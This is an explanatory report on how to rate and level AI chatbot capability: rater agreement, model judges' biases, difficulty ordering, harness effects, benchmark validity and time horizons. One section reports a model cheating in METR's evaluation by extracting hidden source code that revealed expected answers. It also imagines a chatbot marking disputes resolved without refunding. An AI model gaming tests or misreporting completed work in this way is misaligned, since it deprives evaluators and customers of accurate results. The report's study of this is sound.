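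Training doesn't remove these errors. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (Bannò, Knill and Gales, 2026) used 140 English essays, nearly all by learners, each marked by the same 80 trained raters. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was only 0.30 for overall quality and 0.17 for the writer's involvement. Keeping only the 12 raters whose marks fitted a Rasch model on every aspect raised the figures to 0.58 and 0.41. The other 68 were not necessarily wrong, since a rater can fail to fit the model by noticing something the rest missed.

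Like the Swiss team, Bannò and colleagues corrected statistically for rater severity. They gave each essay a "fair average", the score it would get from a rater of average severity.

### What a high correlation can hide

Suppose two people rate five conversations on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Conversation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater B | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

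Rater A's and rater B's ratings correlate at 1.0, but the two raters never give a conversation the same level. If level 4 is the pass mark, A passes two conversations and B passes three.

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. If A's and B's ratings were paired at random, they would match 16 per cent of the time, so kappa is (0 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or −0.19. That is too harsh for ordered levels, because it treats a miss by one level like a miss by four. Weighted kappa penalises larger differences more heavily. With the usual squared weights it is

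κ = 1 − (mean squared difference observed) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

The observed value here is 1 and the chance value is 5, so weighted kappa is 0.80.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the conversations. One version measures consistency and ignores a constant gap between raters, so it gives 1.0 here. The version for absolute agreement counts the gap as error and gives 0.83. A reported value is hard to interpret unless readers know which version produced it.

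These figures also depend on how varied the conversations are. Removing the best and worst conversations leaves the raters exactly one level apart but lowers weighted kappa from 0.80 to 0.57. An evaluator should therefore publish the average difference in levels alongside any of these statistics.

### Twenty-seven teachers and ten recordings

Gilquin, Bestgen and Granger (2022), in *Assessing EFL Speech*, found such a gap among real raters. They asked 27 secondary-school teachers of English in French-speaking Belgium to apply CEFR scales to ten recordings, each about five minutes long, of university students talking with an interviewer. The teachers averaged 18 years' experience but had no particular experience with the CEFR scales, and the researchers deliberately gave them no training. The teachers rated each speaker's range, accuracy, fluency, pronunciation, coherence and overall level.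 The researchers left out the interaction descriptors because the samples were too short, so the study provides little evidence about rating conversational skill.

For the overall level, the correlation between two teachers averaged 0.65, although for some pairs it was 0.2 or lower. On most scales, the teachers' ratings correlated about as well with those of two professional examiners as with each other. But the teachers gave an average level of B2, while the examiners gave an average of C1.

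The reason for the gap is unclear. The teachers were untrained and not native speakers of English, whereas the examiners were highly trained native speakers. Gilquin and colleagues also suggest that teachers avoided the top levels because they felt insecure. This is hard to check because the examiners had placed all ten recordings between B2 and C2, where severity and avoidance of extremes both lower the ratings. Recordings of beginners would help distinguish the two, since severe raters would mark them down and raters who avoid extremes would mark them up.

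The two groups also seem to have listened for different things. The teachers' overall ratings were closest to their ratings for range and accuracy, while the examiners' overall ratings were closest to their ratings for fluency and coherence. Accuracy ratings did not depend only on the number of errors. One speaker made only 1.3 errors per 100 words but got an average of B1 for accuracy, perhaps because they often fell back on phrases such as "I don't know".

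Ten recordings are too few to establish how large the gap usually is. The researchers also chose only recordings on which the examiners agreed about the overall level, so the comparison may make the examiners look more consistent than they are.

### How far people agree about chatbots

Raters' agreement on chatbot conversations varies widely, depending largely on what researchers ask them to judge. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), six clinicians rated chatbots' responses in 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation on a scale from best practice to high potential for harm, and overall reliability was 0.77. Clinicians presumably share a professional standard for such cases.

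Ratings of conflict resolution and project management in *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026) were less reliable, with kappa between experts of 0.45 to 0.64 even after several rounds of calibration. These figures include agreement on whether to give a score at all, and some of the *SAFE-Teen* figures largely reflect agreement on whether a criterion applied. Raters who agree that a criterion applies can still choose different levels.

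Tone is even harder to rate consistently. In *MATRI* (2026), a study of an assistant for maternal health, weighted kappa between experts was 0.45 for answer correctness and only 0.14 for communication quality. In *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (2026), three experts agreed fairly well on whether a reply gave unsolicited advice (0.54 to 0.70) but less well on whether it validated the user's emotions (0.25 to 0.58). Judging validation requires more interpretation than identifying advice, which a rater can point to in the text.

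Raters can choose the better of two replies without defined levels, and the teachers in Gilquin's study found ranking easier than rating. Raters of spoken dialogues in *MTalk-Bench* (2025) agreed more often in side-by-side comparisons than when they used rubrics, although the study reports agreement rates that don't correct for chance. In *AttuneBench* (2026), which covers emotional intelligence, kappa for such preferences was between −0.02 and 0.23, so one pair of raters agreed no more than chance would predict. Comparisons are also norm-referenced, meaning that they judge replies against each other, so they can't show what level a reply reaches.

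Even careful raters may disagree about tone, because they, like customers, differ in what they find reassuring. A company may learn more from the spread of ratings than from a consensus level that few of its customers would agree with.

### Model judges as a substitute

By these measures, model judges often do about as well as people. The table gives kappa, but the studies use different versions of it, so values can be compared only within a row.

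| What the raters judged | People with one another | Model judge with people |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict resolution and project management (*Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*) | 0.45 to 0.64 | Similar |
| Empathy, average of six aspects (*Discourse Diversity*) | 0.52 to 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Checklist items (*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*) | 0.62 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
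| Communication quality (*MATRI*) | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The comparison slightly favoured the empathy judge, because the researchers compared it with the median of three experts, which smooths out individual quirks, but compared the experts with one another in pairs. A good average can also hide failures on particular criteria. In the persona study, agreement was low for two dimensions, so the researchers sensibly used those only for qualitative description. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), a judge matched the majority of outside experts in 83 per cent of cases, but judges tended to do worse on criteria that also divided the experts.

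Model judges can also apply CEFR descriptors. Bannò, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language-based Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using LLMs*, gave an open model, Qwen 2.5 72B, transcripts of learners' answers in an English speaking test. For each of ten aspects, such as fluency, the model chose the best-fitting descriptor, and the researchers converted its probabilities into a score. If the model gives B1 (level 3) a probability of 60 per cent and B2 (level 4) 40 per cent, the score is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4. The averaged scores correlated with human ones at 0.76, compared with 0.82 for a model trained on recordings from the same test. That is impressive for a model with no special training, but the correlation would be the same if the model had marked every learner a level too low. The learners gave short answers and talks, so there was little conversation to judge.

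### Severity and drift in model judges

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, directly examined how severely models score. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays from 0 to 1,000. Their scores correlated about equally well with human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but the average scores of the harshest and mildest models were 219 points apart. On four sets of English essays, two trained people differed by about 1 per cent of the scale on average, while the models' averages were spread over 15 to 33 per cent. Averaging repeated ratings by the same model made its score more stable but did not remove its bias.

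A model judge's scores shift when its maker updates the model. Updating from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the essay scores by 133 points. A company that made this change could conclude that its chatbot had become worse when only the judge had changed. Sunkavalli recommends scoring a fixed set of essays with both versions. In the study, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes.

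Calibrating a judge on essays that people have scored reduces its errors but doesn't eliminate them. With a pass mark of 600, one severe judge wrongly failed 56 per cent of all essays. Calibration on 100 essays cut this to 10 per cent but raised wrong passes from 1 to 16 per cent, so about a quarter of the results were still wrong. The study is a single-author preprint about essays, and its Portuguese reference scores came from practice websites, so the exact numbers may not carry over to chatbots. It is still strong evidence that correlation is a poor way to choose a judge.

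Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied many-facet Rasch models to hate speech ratings that nine language models gave to social media comments. The method can show whether the steps of a rating scale are in order. For example, a comment should have to be more hateful to get "strongly agree" than "agree". The steps were out of order for the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, yet the language models agreed well on the violence item, with an alpha of 0.76. High agreement among judges therefore doesn't show that a rubric's levels work as intended.

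People and models also find different cases hard. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted separate Rasch models to ratings of news summaries by people and by 17 fairly small open models. They counted a case as hard if its ratings were still far from those predicted after allowing for severity and quality. Between the human experts and the larger models, estimates of quality correlated at 0.69 but estimates of difficulty at only 0.09. Models had more trouble judging a summary's faithfulness to its source, and people had more trouble judging its coherence. An evaluator who sends people only the cases on which model judges disagree may therefore miss many that need checking.

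### When descriptors and examples help

Adding detail to a rubric doesn't reliably improve a judge. In Yoshida's *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring* (2025), three of four models scored essays about as accurately with a simplified rubric as with the full one, and the fourth did worse with more detail. A scale can also have too many levels. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that for some criteria, five levels were too fine even for human experts, so the language models' developers sometimes used yes-or-no questions.

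Examples help most when they resemble the material the judge has to rate. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, gave GPT-4o three sample essays on the same topic, along with more context and a separate request for each criterion. Agreement with people rose for every criterion, in one case from a rank correlation of 0.44 to 0.55. In a test of instruction following, the examples came from other questions and added little to the effect of separate requests. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), short examples within the criteria raised agreement by 2 to 4 per cent, but longer wording written by a model lowered it.

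Asking each question in a separate request is the more dependable improvement. In the instruction-following test, GPT-4o's agreement with people rose from 0.17 to 0.46 when it answered the questions one by one instead of all at once. Sunkavalli found that separate requests roughly halved the halo effect.

Revising a rubric seems to work better if someone checks it against human ratings. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026) compared human and model ratings of teachers' chatbots and rewrote the descriptions that had caused disagreement. Weighted kappa then rose from 0.81 to 0.88. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), a model rewrote the clauses on which five model judges disagreed, without using human ratings. For news summaries, the judges then agreed more with one another but no more with human experts. For medical conversations and other dialogues, neither kind of agreement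 clearly improved.

### Length, position and family

Model judges can also respond to features unrelated to quality. Huynh and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these judges tend to prefer longer texts and that a text's position in the prompt can affect its rating. In the CEFR study by Bannò, Ma and colleagues, the order of the descriptors noticeably affected the results for three of the ten aspects, including grammatical accuracy, so the researchers averaged the results over three random orders.

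Length bias is harder to correct for because a longer reply may deserve its higher rating. An evaluator can test for the bias by padding some replies with repetition and checking whether their ratings rise.

A judge may also favour models from its own family, perhaps because their style resembles its own. Han and Kim found that three Claude judges agreed with one another more than three small judges from different companies did. But the models in the two groups also differed in size, and related judges can agree without favouring their own family. A direct test would compare the judge's ratings with human ratings, separately for each family of chatbots. A judge that rated its own family half a level too high and the others correctly would be biased towards its own family.

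Using several judges doesn't solve the problem if they share scoring tendencies. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), models nearly always agreed more with one another than with people.

### When the system is better than its rater

All these checks use human ratings as the standard, which works only while people can recognise a good answer. Some of Gilquin's teachers had trouble telling C1 from C2. Similarly, someone with basic knowledge of contract law may mark a chatbot's correct but unfamiliar argument as a mistake, or accept a persuasive error. More raters of the same ability won't help much, because they will tend to miss the same things. A weaker model judge has the same limitation.

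One solution is to give the rater information that the chatbot lacks. If the evaluator invents the billing dispute herself, she knows which charge is wrong and can check the chatbot's conclusion even if she couldn't work it out as quickly as the chatbot. She can also plant errors in transcripts to see where her raters start to miss them. If they catch 18 of 20 errors in simple disputes but only 6 of 20 in complicated ones, their ratings of complicated disputes are too unreliable to support a high level.

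The evaluator can also check the records for the outcome, such as whether the correct refund reached the customer's account. No rater then has to understand how the chatbot worked out the refund. This check can replace a judgement about whether the chatbot completed the task, but it requires many cases. A company needs about 430 disputes for each chatbot to reliably distinguish one that settles 95 per cent of disputes from one that settles 90 per cent.

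Outcomes are less useful for judging how the chatbot behaved. A customer may stop calling because the chatbot solved her problem or because it wrongly convinced her that she had no claim. A rater still has to read the transcript, but can answer narrower questions, such as whether the chatbot stated the refund policy correctly, by comparing the transcript with the policy.

Some conversations have no outcome to check apart from people's reactions. If a chatbot is meant to comfort someone after a bereavement, that person's view of whether it helped is much of the evidence, however capable the chatbot is. But a stranger rating the transcript may disagree, and the person's own view may change a month later.

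## From task results to a level

Once raters have judged a few hundred staged disputes, the company has a success rate for each descriptor. It still has to decide which level those rates indicate, and whether a chatbot at that level can also do the easier tasks nobody tested.

### Whether hard tasks imply easy ones

An examiner using a scale for human language learners assumes that a learner who can dispute a traffic ticket can also order a meal. The same kind of assumption is sometimes badly wrong for language models.

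In a widely shared test, someone who wants to wash their car asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that most of the 53 models tested recommended walking. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) gives examples from Gemini and DeepSeek, which listed reasons that driving 50 metres is inefficient. The paper attributes the error to salience bias, meaning that the stated distance influences the answer too much and the unstated need to have the car there influences it too little.

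Another popular example is weaker evidence. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think won a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got only about half right. People get 90.1 per cent right, according to the United Nations University (UNU). But reading a clock face is a visual task, so this contrast is a reason to publish a profile and doesn't show that any single scale is out of order.

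Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, compared how difficult thousands of exam questions were for language models and for people. They treated 21 models as a class of students, gave them four exams that people had taken, and fitted a Rasch model to the models' answers to estimate each question's difficulty for them.

| Exam | Correlation between the two orders | Hardest third for people: share that over 90 per cent of models solved | Easiest third for people: share that most models failed |
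|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4 per cent | 0.0 per cent |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5 per cent | 0.0 per cent |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2 per cent | 1.3 per cent |

The correlations are low, but the last column shows that most models almost never failed a question that people found easy. So on these exams a model that could do the hard questions could usually do the easy ones too. Much of the disagreement came from questions that people found hard but nearly every model could answer, which are difficult to rank by how hard they are for models. The last column could still miss weaknesses in individual models, since it counts a question only if most of the models failed it. Exam questions are also a familiar kind of text for language models, whereas the car-wash question was probably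 new to them.

Results on puzzles are similarly mixed. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word. For example, a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a lawyer all lead to "advocaat". Three people attempted each of the 200 test puzzles. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5 per cent of the puzzles that none of the three people solved, 90.4 per cent of those that one person solved, 93.4 per cent of those that two solved, and 95.3 per cent of those that all three solved. The model did better on puzzles that more people solved, but its success rate varied much less than theirs, and it still missed about one in twenty of the puzzles that all three people solved.

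Spelling puzzles produced sharper reversals. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), people easily found words such as "data" and "papa", but models missed them more than 92 per cent of the time, although the words were clearly in the models' vocabulary.

A model can even contain good information about which problems people find hard without failing on the same ones. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of 60 models. The classifiers could predict how hard people find a competition mathematics problem (a correlation of about 0.88), but they were much worse at predicting how hard it is for models.

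The human order is therefore a reasonable first guess for a machine, with exceptions that are hard to predict. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence and "holes" of high error, often on prompts that look alike. An evaluator can look for holes by testing a sample of the lower descriptors. Twenty spot checks have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one failure if the chatbot fails one in ten of these descriptors, but only a 33 per cent chance if it fails one in fifty.

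### Rules for combining results

Suppose a level has five descriptors, and the company's chatbot gets these results:

- identifies the disputed charge: 95 per cent
- explains the refund policy: 95 per cent
- asks for missing information: 90 per cent
- copes when the customer changes the request: 85 per cent
- uses a corrected invoice number: 45 per cent

Whether the chatbot reaches the level depends on the rule, even if everyone agrees on a bar of 80 per cent.

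| Rule | Result | Reaches the level? |
|---|---|---|
| The mean must reach the bar | 82 per cent | Yes |
| The geometric mean must reach the bar | 79 per cent | No, narrowly |
| Most descriptors must reach the bar | Four of five do | Yes |
| Every descriptor must reach the bar | The lowest is 45 per cent | No |

Taking the mean lets a strength make up for a weakness. That is sensible if a customer would accept the exchange, as she might if the chatbot were bad at small talk but good at everything else. It makes no sense here, because a perfect explanation of the refund policy is worthless if the refund is for the wrong invoice. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) takes a middle course called soft-min pooling, which gives a system's weakest abilities the most influence without ignoring the rest.

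Requiring every descriptor to reach the bar would protect this customer, but it needs a lot of data. Suppose a better chatbot has a true success rate of 85 per cent on all five descriptors. If the evaluator tests each descriptor with 20 conversations, the chatbot has an 83 per cent chance of reaching 80 per cent on any one of them. Its chance of doing so on all five is 0.83^5, or about 39 per cent, so it will probably fail through bad luck. With 100 conversations per descriptor, its chance of passing rises to about 71 per cent. The rule also gets stricter with each descriptor added to the level.

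A workable compromise is to name the descriptors essential to the job, require the chatbot to meet the bar on each of them, and average its results on the others. The company should choose the essential descriptors before it sees any results. Otherwise, if the chatbot handles corrected invoice numbers badly, its maker will be tempted to argue that this skill was never essential.

Another choice arises when a system passes level 3 but fails level 2. The system is at level 1 if levels are strictly cumulative, and at level 3 if the highest pass counts. A buyer would learn more from a rating such as "Level 3, except that it loses corrected details". If there are more than two or three such exceptions, the full profile would be more useful.

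### How often is often enough

Scale makers have used different thresholds for success. The usual Rasch convention and the ADeLe abilities use 50 per cent, North and Jones suggested about 80 per cent for language tests, and the OECD requires AI to perform "robustly and reliably" without giving a number. The table shows how much these choices matter. The logits measure how far ability must exceed difficulty, and the last column assumes that errors are independent.

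| Success per task | Logits | Failures in 1,000 tasks | Chance of ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0 | 500 | 0.1 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 1.4 | 200 | 11 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 2.9 | 50 | 60 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 4.6 | 10 | 90 per cent |

A bar of 50 per cent is good for comparing systems, because the curve is steepest there and an analyst can locate the point with relatively few tasks. But it is a poor description of what anyone can rely on. "Robust and reliable" suggests a higher bar but doesn't specify it, so one expert may take it to mean 90 per cent and another 99 per cent. The difference is 2.4 logits, which is more than two bands on the Swiss scale.

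Conversations make the problem worse because they have many turns. A chatbot that handles 95 per cent of turns correctly gets through only about 60 per cent of ten-turn conversations without an error (0.95^10). To get through 95 per cent of them without an error, it would have to handle about 99.5 per cent of turns correctly.

Errors are rarely independent. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter score that counts a success only if the model succeeds on all ten variants of a prompt. On word-count instructions, GPT-5 fell from 96 to 88 per cent, and Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, fell from 83 to 40 per cent. If errors were independent, the stricter scores would be about 66 and 16 per cent. The models' failures apparently cluster on certain prompts, so multiplying success rates gives too low an estimate in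 these cases.

In a dispute, the dependence between turns can raise or lower the chance of success. The customer may notice a mistake and correct it, or a wrong invoice number in the second turn may spoil the next eight. Measuring success over whole conversations is therefore safer than calculating it from single turns. Even then, a chatbot would have to settle 59 disputes in a row before the company could be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is at least 95 per cent.

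### The same model under different conditions

A result also depends on elicitation, and the effect can be larger than the difference between two levels. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car-wash question with three system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. With a short prompt that asked for structured reasoning, the model gave the right answer 20 times out of 20, and 100 out of 100 in a repeat. When the same request was part of two longer prompts of the kind used in real products, the model was right 6 times out of 20 with one and never with the other.

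The comparison uses only one question, but it is worrying for anyone who runs a helpline. Sonnet 4.6 evidently has the ability, since it can answer the question every time. But a company's chatbot usually works under a long prompt of instructions about tone, refunds and opening hours, and a test with a short, clean prompt may be a poor predictor of how it will do under those conditions.

The best recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September 2026 scores of OpenAI's newest flagship model with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses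 long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 per cent | 98.6 per cent |
| High | 54.8 per cent | 99.9 per cent |
| Medium | 38.6 per cent | 98.4 per cent |
| Low | 17.5 per cent | 98.0 per cent |
| None | 35.2 per cent | 96.7 per cent |

Astra performed better with the Provider Adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The model was the same in both cases, and the difference came from what it retained of its earlier work.

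ARC Prize publishes both scores because they have different uses. The Standard harness treats all companies' models alike, so it is better for comparing them. The Provider Adapter is better for measuring what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9 per cent spread alongside a score of 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that the harness greatly affected Sol's score.

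Memory also matters in conversation. A helpline's software may drop old messages to save money, or replace them with a summary that omits a corrected invoice number. The company should therefore test the chatbot with the prompt, tools and memory it will have in service, and the reported level should specify these conditions, as a CEFR descriptor specifies slow and clear speech.

### Contamination and ceilings

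Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or very similar ones. The model then does better on the test than on new tasks of the same difficulty. This seems to have happened with GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, because models did significantly worse when researchers gave them new problems of the same kind.

Evaluators can estimate how much help a model could get from memory. Van Noord and Voors took their clues from Dutch Wikipedia, so they ran an ordinary text search that matched the clues to Wikipedia's descriptions. The search picked the right answer from 2,087 candidates 69 per cent of the time, so a model that remembered those pages well would have a large advantage. Memory alone can't explain the results, though, because every open model they tested scored below 40 per cent. Staged conversations are easier to protect from memorisation,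 because the evaluator can publish the descriptors and still write new customers, invoices and mistakes for each round of testing.

Some tests also contain invalid questions. Stanford HAI cites a review that found them in several benchmarks, ranging from 2 per cent of the questions in one mathematics set to 42 per cent in GSM8K. When a model scores near the top of such a test, its remaining errors may be due to faulty questions.

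Successful tests soon stop distinguishing between systems. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. This matters less to a buyer than to a researcher. If every chatbot on the market can use a corrected invoice number, that is still useful for the buyer to know, even though the descriptor no longer helps her choose. The researcher can no longer use it to track progress.

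A full score can also lead people to read too much into the top level. ARC Prize calibrated its games on members of the public, and Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels. This is a remarkable result for learning unfamiliar games, but ARC Prize explicitly doesn't claim that Astra has reached general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, whereas billing disputes have fewer fixed rules and the customer may not know what she wants.

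### What benchmark makers measure

A level computed from benchmarks inherits their flaws. The best evidence about how common these flaws are comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed benchmarks for construct validity, or whether the score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure.

The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then read the remaining papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each, a reviewer recorded how the benchmark's makers had defined the ability being tested, chosen the tasks, scored the answers and justified their claims.

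| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The makers define the ability they want to measure | 78.2 per cent |
| The ability is a composite of several others | 61.2 per cent |
| The tasks are complete real-world tasks | Under 10 per cent |
| Exact matching is at least part of the scoring | 81.3 per cent |
| The makers compare results with a human baseline | 32.4 per cent |
| The makers compare the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2 per cent |
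| The makers report uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0 per cent |
| The makers give evidence for construct validity | 53.4 per cent |

Of the definitions the makers did give, 47.8 per cent were contested. People disagree, for example, about what "harmlessness" covers. A level for such an ability would be uncertain both because its definition is disputed and because the score itself is uncertain.

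Reusing exams written for people causes subtler problems. Bean and colleagues mention a mathematics exam that candidates take without a calculator. The exam therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger ones. Human exams also rarely ask the same question in several phrasings, although a slight change of wording can make a model fail.

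The review's percentages are approximate, because two reviewers who independently coded the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.52). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and a benchmark may be valid even if its makers never argued that it was. Still, these limits do not easily explain the scarcity of real-world tasks and statistical tests. Benchmarks that rely on exact matching are also of little use to a buyer who wants to know how well a system converses.

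Bean and colleagues recommend that test makers define the ability, measure its parts separately, check for unrelated demands such as awkward answer formats, and analyse the errors. Error analysis is probably the cheapest of these steps for a company. If most of its chatbot's failed disputes involve a badly formatted date, the test has measured formatting rather than the ability to handle disputes.

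They also recommend comparing a new benchmark with existing ones. Scores should agree across tests of the same ability and agree less across tests of different abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach, long familiar in psychology, to 56 AI benchmarks.

### Time horizons

One serious alternative to levels measures ability in a familiar unit, time. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the system completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is not a measure of how long the system can keep working. A system with a two-hour horizon may finish or fail a two-hour task in minutes.

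The method resembles ADeLe's but uses human working time on software tasks instead of a rated demand. Hours are easier to interpret than levels, and the scale has no top as long as someone can supply longer tasks. A manager who wants to delegate self-contained programming jobs can learn more from a time horizon than from a CEFR-style level.

In June 2026, METR (2026) could not give a usable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its own harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

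| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left it with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most, although this option sounds the fairest. The choice also affects how Sol compares with other models. With the standard method, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. If the cheating counted as success, Sol would appear far ahead.

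Performance, capability and propensity are hard to separate here. Sol might have solved some of these tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut, so the lowest figure may understate what it can do. Descriptor scales have the same problem. A chatbot that marks a dispute as "resolved" without issuing the refund will get a high rating if the rater checks only the status field.

Using a time horizon also means ordering tasks by human difficulty, on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for machines. That is plausible for programming, but length is a poor guide to difficulty in conversation. Telling a customer that her late husband's account is overdrawn takes two minutes, but it requires far more care than reading out forty transactions, which takes longer. METR's tasks, like ADeLe's questions, also don't involve a conversation partner.

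### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Epoch AI explains that its statistical model is similar to those of item response theory, but with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. Because the sets of models tested on each benchmark overlap, Epoch can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, much as the Swiss team linked its questionnaires.

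The index deals with two of the problems above. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones extend the scale. The order of difficulty comes from models' results, so the index doesn't have to assume that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for machines. It does assume that one order fits all models reasonably well.

An index value means little by itself, so Epoch AI also converts it into an expected score on each benchmark. A model's scores can differ widely between benchmarks. GPT-5 mini, with an index of about 142 at medium effort, got 78 per cent on a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition and 19 per cent on the much harder FrontierMath. This approach is probably the best of the three for predicting a model's score on a benchmark that nobody has run yet. The ADeLe results support this, since a single difficulty rating predicted success on new benchmarks nearly as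 well as 18 separate demands did.

| | Descriptor level | Time horizon | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the order of difficulty comes from | Ratings of people, or expert judgement | The time people need | The results of AI models |
| What it predicts best | Tasks like those described, under the stated conditions | Self-contained software tasks of a given length | Scores on other benchmarks, and the pace of progress |
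| What it leaves out about conversation | Situations the descriptors don't mention | The other person | Which conversational abilities are weak |

A company that wants a chatbot for billing disputes could sensibly use the index to choose three or four candidates, because a model with a low value is unlikely to follow a complicated dispute. Among models with similar values, the index doesn't help with the question of the corrected invoice number. To answer that, the company still has to simulate disputes, using the prompt and memory the chatbot will have in service, and count how many end with the right refund.

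## Whether capability levels capture risk

Testing a billing chatbot on staged disputes shows a company roughly what the chatbot can do, but not how much damage it could cause. The damage also depends on how readily the chatbot grants refunds, how large a refund it can issue without a person's approval, and how many customers use it. One company could therefore lose far more money than another using the same chatbot at the same capability level.

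Developers of the most capable models have a similar problem with cyberattacks and weapons. They have mostly dealt with it by describing levels of dangerous ability and promising stronger safeguards once a model reaches them.

### Capability thresholds as descriptor scales

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels, High and Critical. The table summarizes the cybersecurity levels. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, and a hardened system has extra protection.

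| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, by automating whole operations or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Develop zero-day exploits of all severities, or devise and carry out new strategies of attack |
| Targets | Reasonably hardened | Hardened; for zero-day exploits, many critical real-world systems |
| Human help | No stated limit | None, or only a general goal |
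| When OpenAI requires safeguards | Before release | During development as well |

The High and Critical descriptors are "can do" statements with conditions, much like the CEFR's. A human attacker has to do less of the work at Critical than at High, just as the other speaker in a conversation has to do less as a learner moves from A2 to B2.

The last row has no counterpart in the CEFR, which leaves ministries and universities to decide the consequences of each level. OpenAI's scale includes the consequences. The company will not release a model at High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and it requires safeguards for a model at Critical even if it never plans to release it.

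The descriptors don't define how many systems count as "many" or how much protection makes a system "hardened". Like the OECD's levels, they also don't specify how often a model has to succeed.

Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 concerns novel ones. Anthropic has narrowed the wording of CB-2, and the blogger thezvi objects to the change in *Claude Opus 4.8*. The earlier description covered a model that could "significantly help threat actors". The later one covers only a model that could "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise", where the experts are world-leading specialists. A model that halved the time an expert team needed, but could not replace any of its members, might meet the earlier description but would not meet the later one.

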